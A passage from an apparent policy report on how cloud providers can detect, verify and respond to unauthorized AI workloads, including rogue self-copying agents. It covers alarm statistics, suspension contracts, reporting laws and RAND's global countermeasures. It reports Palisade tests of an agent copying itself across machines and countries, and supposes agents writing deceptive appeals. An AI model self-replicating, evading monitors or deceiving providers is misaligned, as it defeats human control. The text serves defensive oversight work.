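This rate is based on one event, so it is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 70 to 15,000 alarms a day, assuming the alarms are independent. The rate was also measured mostly on an idle GPU. Kimpson's upper limit for inference, 6.3 alarms an hour per GPU, would mean about 150,000 alarms a day on 1,000 busy GPUs. A provider would need a much longer trial on its own workloads before buying such a system.

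*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for when to respond. Waiting helps if the provider uses the time to gather more evidence.

### Combining evidence

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears in unauthorized jobs than in others:

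new odds = old odds × (rate in unauthorized jobs ÷ rate in other jobs)

An alarm from the classifier multiplies the odds by 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. The table lists three more pieces of evidence about the same job, with rates invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Rate in unauthorized jobs | Rate in other jobs | Odds multiply by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.01% |
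| Classifier alarm | 98.9% | 3.06% | 32 | 0.32% |
| Identity the provider can't confirm | 50% | 5% | 10 | 3.1% |
| Sudden jump in the account's GPU use | 40% | 4% | 10 | 24% |
| Alarm from a probe on the power cable | 90% | 5% | 18 | 85% |

This calculation works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an identity check and a sensor, but not for two sensors that both respond to power draw. A harmless chatbot that processes many long prompts could set off both the classifier and the probe. If the probe flags 60% of the harmless jobs that the classifier flagged, instead of 5%, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the final probability falls from 85% to 33%.

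The probe is more useful when a regulator suspects the operator of replaying old sensor readings, a risk that Gargiulo and Kulp note. If the GPU's counters indicate inference but the probe indicates training, the disagreement is a good reason to inspect.

Rahman and Tajdari suggest monitoring chips, clusters and whole facilities, so that an evader has to defeat every layer. That requires an alarm from any one layer to be enough to start an investigation. With the classifier and probe rates in the table, and assuming independence, investigating whenever either detector raises an alarm would catch 99.9% of unauthorized jobs but also flag 7.9% of harmless ones. Waiting for alarms from both would catch 89% of unauthorized jobs and flag 0.15% of harmless ones. It makes sense to do quick, simple checks after one alarm and save suspension for cases with stronger evidence.

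### The response, in order

The table gives a possible order of response, with the least disruptive steps mostly at the start. The decision-makers are suggestions.

| Step | Who decides | Legal power | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Analyst | The provider's terms and privacy policy | Wasted staff time, or more time for a thief |
| Contact the account owner | Analyst | The customer relationship | A warning to the thief |
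| Preserve records | Incident manager | Terms and privacy law, or a court order | Lost evidence, or needless storage of private data |
| Limit network access | Software, within limits a manager has set | The contract's suspension clause | Slower service for an honest customer |
| Suspend the workload | Senior manager on call | The contract's suspension clause | An outage at a hospital or business |
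| Notify other providers and authorities | Legal department | Terms, reporting laws and data-sharing laws | A false accusation, or a late warning |
| Search for further copies | Each provider, in its own records | Terms, or a court order for more private data | Suspicion of unrelated customers |

Even a correct alarm may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson's signature check flagged a training run that discarded all its updates, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone has produced a new model. He adds that an operator may have departed from its declaration by mistake or out of necessity. The analyst should therefore ask what the job was before accusing anyone.

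The provider should save the records and a copy of the machine's memory before shutting it down, because shutting it down erases the memory. Billing records and network logs reveal little about a customer's work, but a copy of the memory could contain patient records or a valuable model. The provider could encrypt that copy and open it only with the owner's consent or a court order. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider can't read the copy anyway.

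To find further copies, the provider can search for accounts with the same image hash, payment details or outside connections. These matches need checking too. If 1% of 50,000 accounts use the same public image, the search returns 500 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. Stolen keys and unusual server addresses are better clues because few honest customers share them.

### What contracts allow

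Large providers already have broad powers to suspend customers. The customer agreement of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets the company suspend all or part of a service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The customer gets no service credits during the suspension, and AWS may end the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days.

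According to ConductAtlas, AWS's acceptable use policy allows the company to suspend an account without warning and report the matter to law enforcement, and Google Cloud's terms allow it to suspend a customer without first giving them a chance to fix the problem.

The word "reasonably" in AWS's agreement matters because a provider would have difficulty defending a suspension based only on a classifier whose alarms are false 310 times out of 311. It would have a much stronger case if an unverified identity, a change in the account's history and an independent sensor all supported the suspension.

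Some Google contracts let the company suspend a use automatically in a security emergency, but only to the minimum extent and for the minimum time necessary (Law Insider, *Emergency Security Issues Sample Clauses*). This is a good model for responding to alarms because it favors limiting one machine over closing a customer's whole account.

When a customer rents servers through a reseller, the reseller can also be involved in suspensions and appeals. AWS requires its customers to suspend any end user they know has caused a violation. Google Cloud tells resellers that a suspended customer has to work with the reseller to restore service. A customer could therefore lose its servers because of a large provider's decision and have to appeal to a small reseller that didn't make that decision.

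### Automatic suspension or human review

In Palisade Research's tests, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself to a new machine. Someone who reviews an alarm within 15 minutes may therefore stop the first copy, but probably won't if the alarm waits until the next morning. If every copy made another each hour, one copy could become 64 in six hours, although the need to find enough vulnerable servers would probably slow the spread.

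Giving the customer time to correct a violation is unsuitable when the workload copies itself. The Google Maps Platform terms quoted by ConductAtlas allow 24 hours, which is reasonable for a mapping service but far too long for such a workload.

Automatic suspension avoids the delay but also acts on false alarms. It is worthwhile if:

chance the alarm is true × harm prevented > chance it is false × cost of a wrongful suspension

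To justify a suspension based on the classifier alone, the harm prevented would have to be about 310 times the harm done by a wrongful suspension. If the probability that the workload is a rogue copy were 85%, the ratio would have to be only about one sixth. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from one rogue copy, but these ratios still show how much evidence a provider should want before letting software suspend a customer.

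A speed limit is a less drastic automatic response. At 10 megabits per second, the weights of the largest model in Palisade's tests would take 26 hours to send, compared with 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. The lower speed is still enough to send about 300,000 tokens of text per second, so most chatbot users wouldn't notice the limit, but a customer sending a large backup would.

The speed limit doesn't stop an agent from having a new machine download the weights from a public model library. The provider could also block outgoing connections to addresses the customer has never used, but this would interrupt legitimate work more often. It is probably best for software to apply these temporary limits and for a person to decide on suspension. If several independent signals agree and nobody is available within 15 minutes, automatic suspension is reasonable.

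### Warning others

According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from liability and antitrust claims when they shared threat indicators with each other or the government. The act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only through September 2026, so providers need to check whether it still applies before relying on it.

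The United States also passed a law in 2022 to make critical infrastructure companies report incidents, but the government delayed the final rule to May 2026. In Europe, the NIS2 Directive expanded security duties in 18 sectors. These laws are aimed at cybersecurity incidents. A hijacked account clearly resembles one, but a rogue copy that pays its bills and attacks nobody may not. California's SB 53 also requires incident reports, but from AI developers, not from the cloud providers that might find a copy.

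There is also no agreed point at which an alarm becomes an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They recommend escalation protocols, regular exercises and disclosure channels, and suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. Bollinger and colleagues add that no single institution combines network, financial and institutional evidence to look for AI systems beyond human control. They want infrastructure providers to share data with independent monitors.

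A useful warning has to include evidence of who or what is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found they needed proper attribution to decide on an international response. A provider that deletes a suspicious server too quickly may stop one copy of an AI but destroy the evidence needed to find the rest.

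Copies can also spread to other countries before a legal request is answered. Palisade's demonstration spanned four countries in less than three hours, whereas a formal request for data from another country can take months. Providers in each country can act sooner under their own contracts. They could immediately suspend a machine that matches a warning and preserve its records, then release private contents only when a valid request arrives. The initial warning needs only technical details, such as server addresses and image hashes, so it doesn't have to name the customer.

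### Appeals and owners who don't answer

ConductAtlas calls sudden suspension a serious risk for businesses that depend on AWS. A suspended customer should at least get a reason, a way to reach someone who can reverse the decision, and an answer within hours if the outage endangers people. A clause collected by Law Insider requires Google to explain a suspension as soon as reasonably possible if the customer asks, but an explanation is less useful than a fast review. Temporary limits should expire automatically unless a person renews them.

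Customers should be able to appeal a suspension without handing over their code and data. A company accused of training could show an invoice from its own client, repeat part of the job while the provider measures it, or let an independent auditor inspect the program. Someone other than the analyst who ordered the suspension should review the appeal.

A customer's failure to answer is weak evidence of a rogue copy, because people go on vacation and small companies miss emails. If the other evidence is strong, the provider can suspend the machine, keep its disk and wait for someone to claim it. Before releasing anything, the provider should verify the claimant's identity in a live interview, since an AI agent could write a convincing appeal. It also needs a fixed date for deleting the disk, because otherwise it might keep an innocent customer's private data indefinitely.

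### If copies have already spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that threatened humanity or the US government. All three could, at least in theory, work worldwide.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long, but a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. The attack could cripple the power grid, and other countries might mistake it for a nuclear first strike.

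Another option is to shut down the internet. Disrupting its routing system would require control of nearly all the main backbone companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might not stop an AI, because other servers keep copies of the records and the AI could use the addresses directly. That system still looks like an easier target than routing, since nine of its 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even if a shutdown succeeded, existing copies of the AI would keep running, and the people fighting them would lose the internet too.

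Finally, defenders could release specialized AI tools to compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more likely to work, partly because defenders could dedicate whole data centers to the tools. But the tools are highly speculative, and one powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and stresses prevention and planning. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, but says they would probably be better if authorities could identify specific targets. This is a strong argument for keeping good records and searching for copies early, because a provider that knows which 20 machines are running a rogue copy can turn them off without disrupting the internet.

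### Testing the whole system

Kimpson recommends running known training to check that a monitor detects it. A provider should test its staff and procedures in the same way, because an alarm is useless if nobody reads it. Harmless planted cases could include:

- a test account that promises to run only inference, then fine-tunes a small public model
- a simulated stolen password, used to rent GPUs in a region the account has never used
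- a transfer of 119 GB of random data between two machines the provider owns
- an unusual but fully authorized job, to see whether staff wrongly suspend it

None of these requires a model that can copy itself. The provider should record how long each case takes to raise an alarm, reach an analyst and lead to a decision. It should also check whether the saved records are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

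A detection rate measured on only a few planted cases is imprecise. If staff find 18 of 20 cases, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. If they find all 100 in a larger test, the rate for cases of that kind is probably at least 97%. The result may not apply to new kinds of evasion, so the testers should keep changing the cases.

Analysts shouldn't know which cases are planted, so a small group outside the team should keep the list and step in before anyone calls the police or warns another provider. The group should confirm that an alarm matches a planted case exactly before telling analysts to stand down. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff let a security test continue after tracing an alarm to it.
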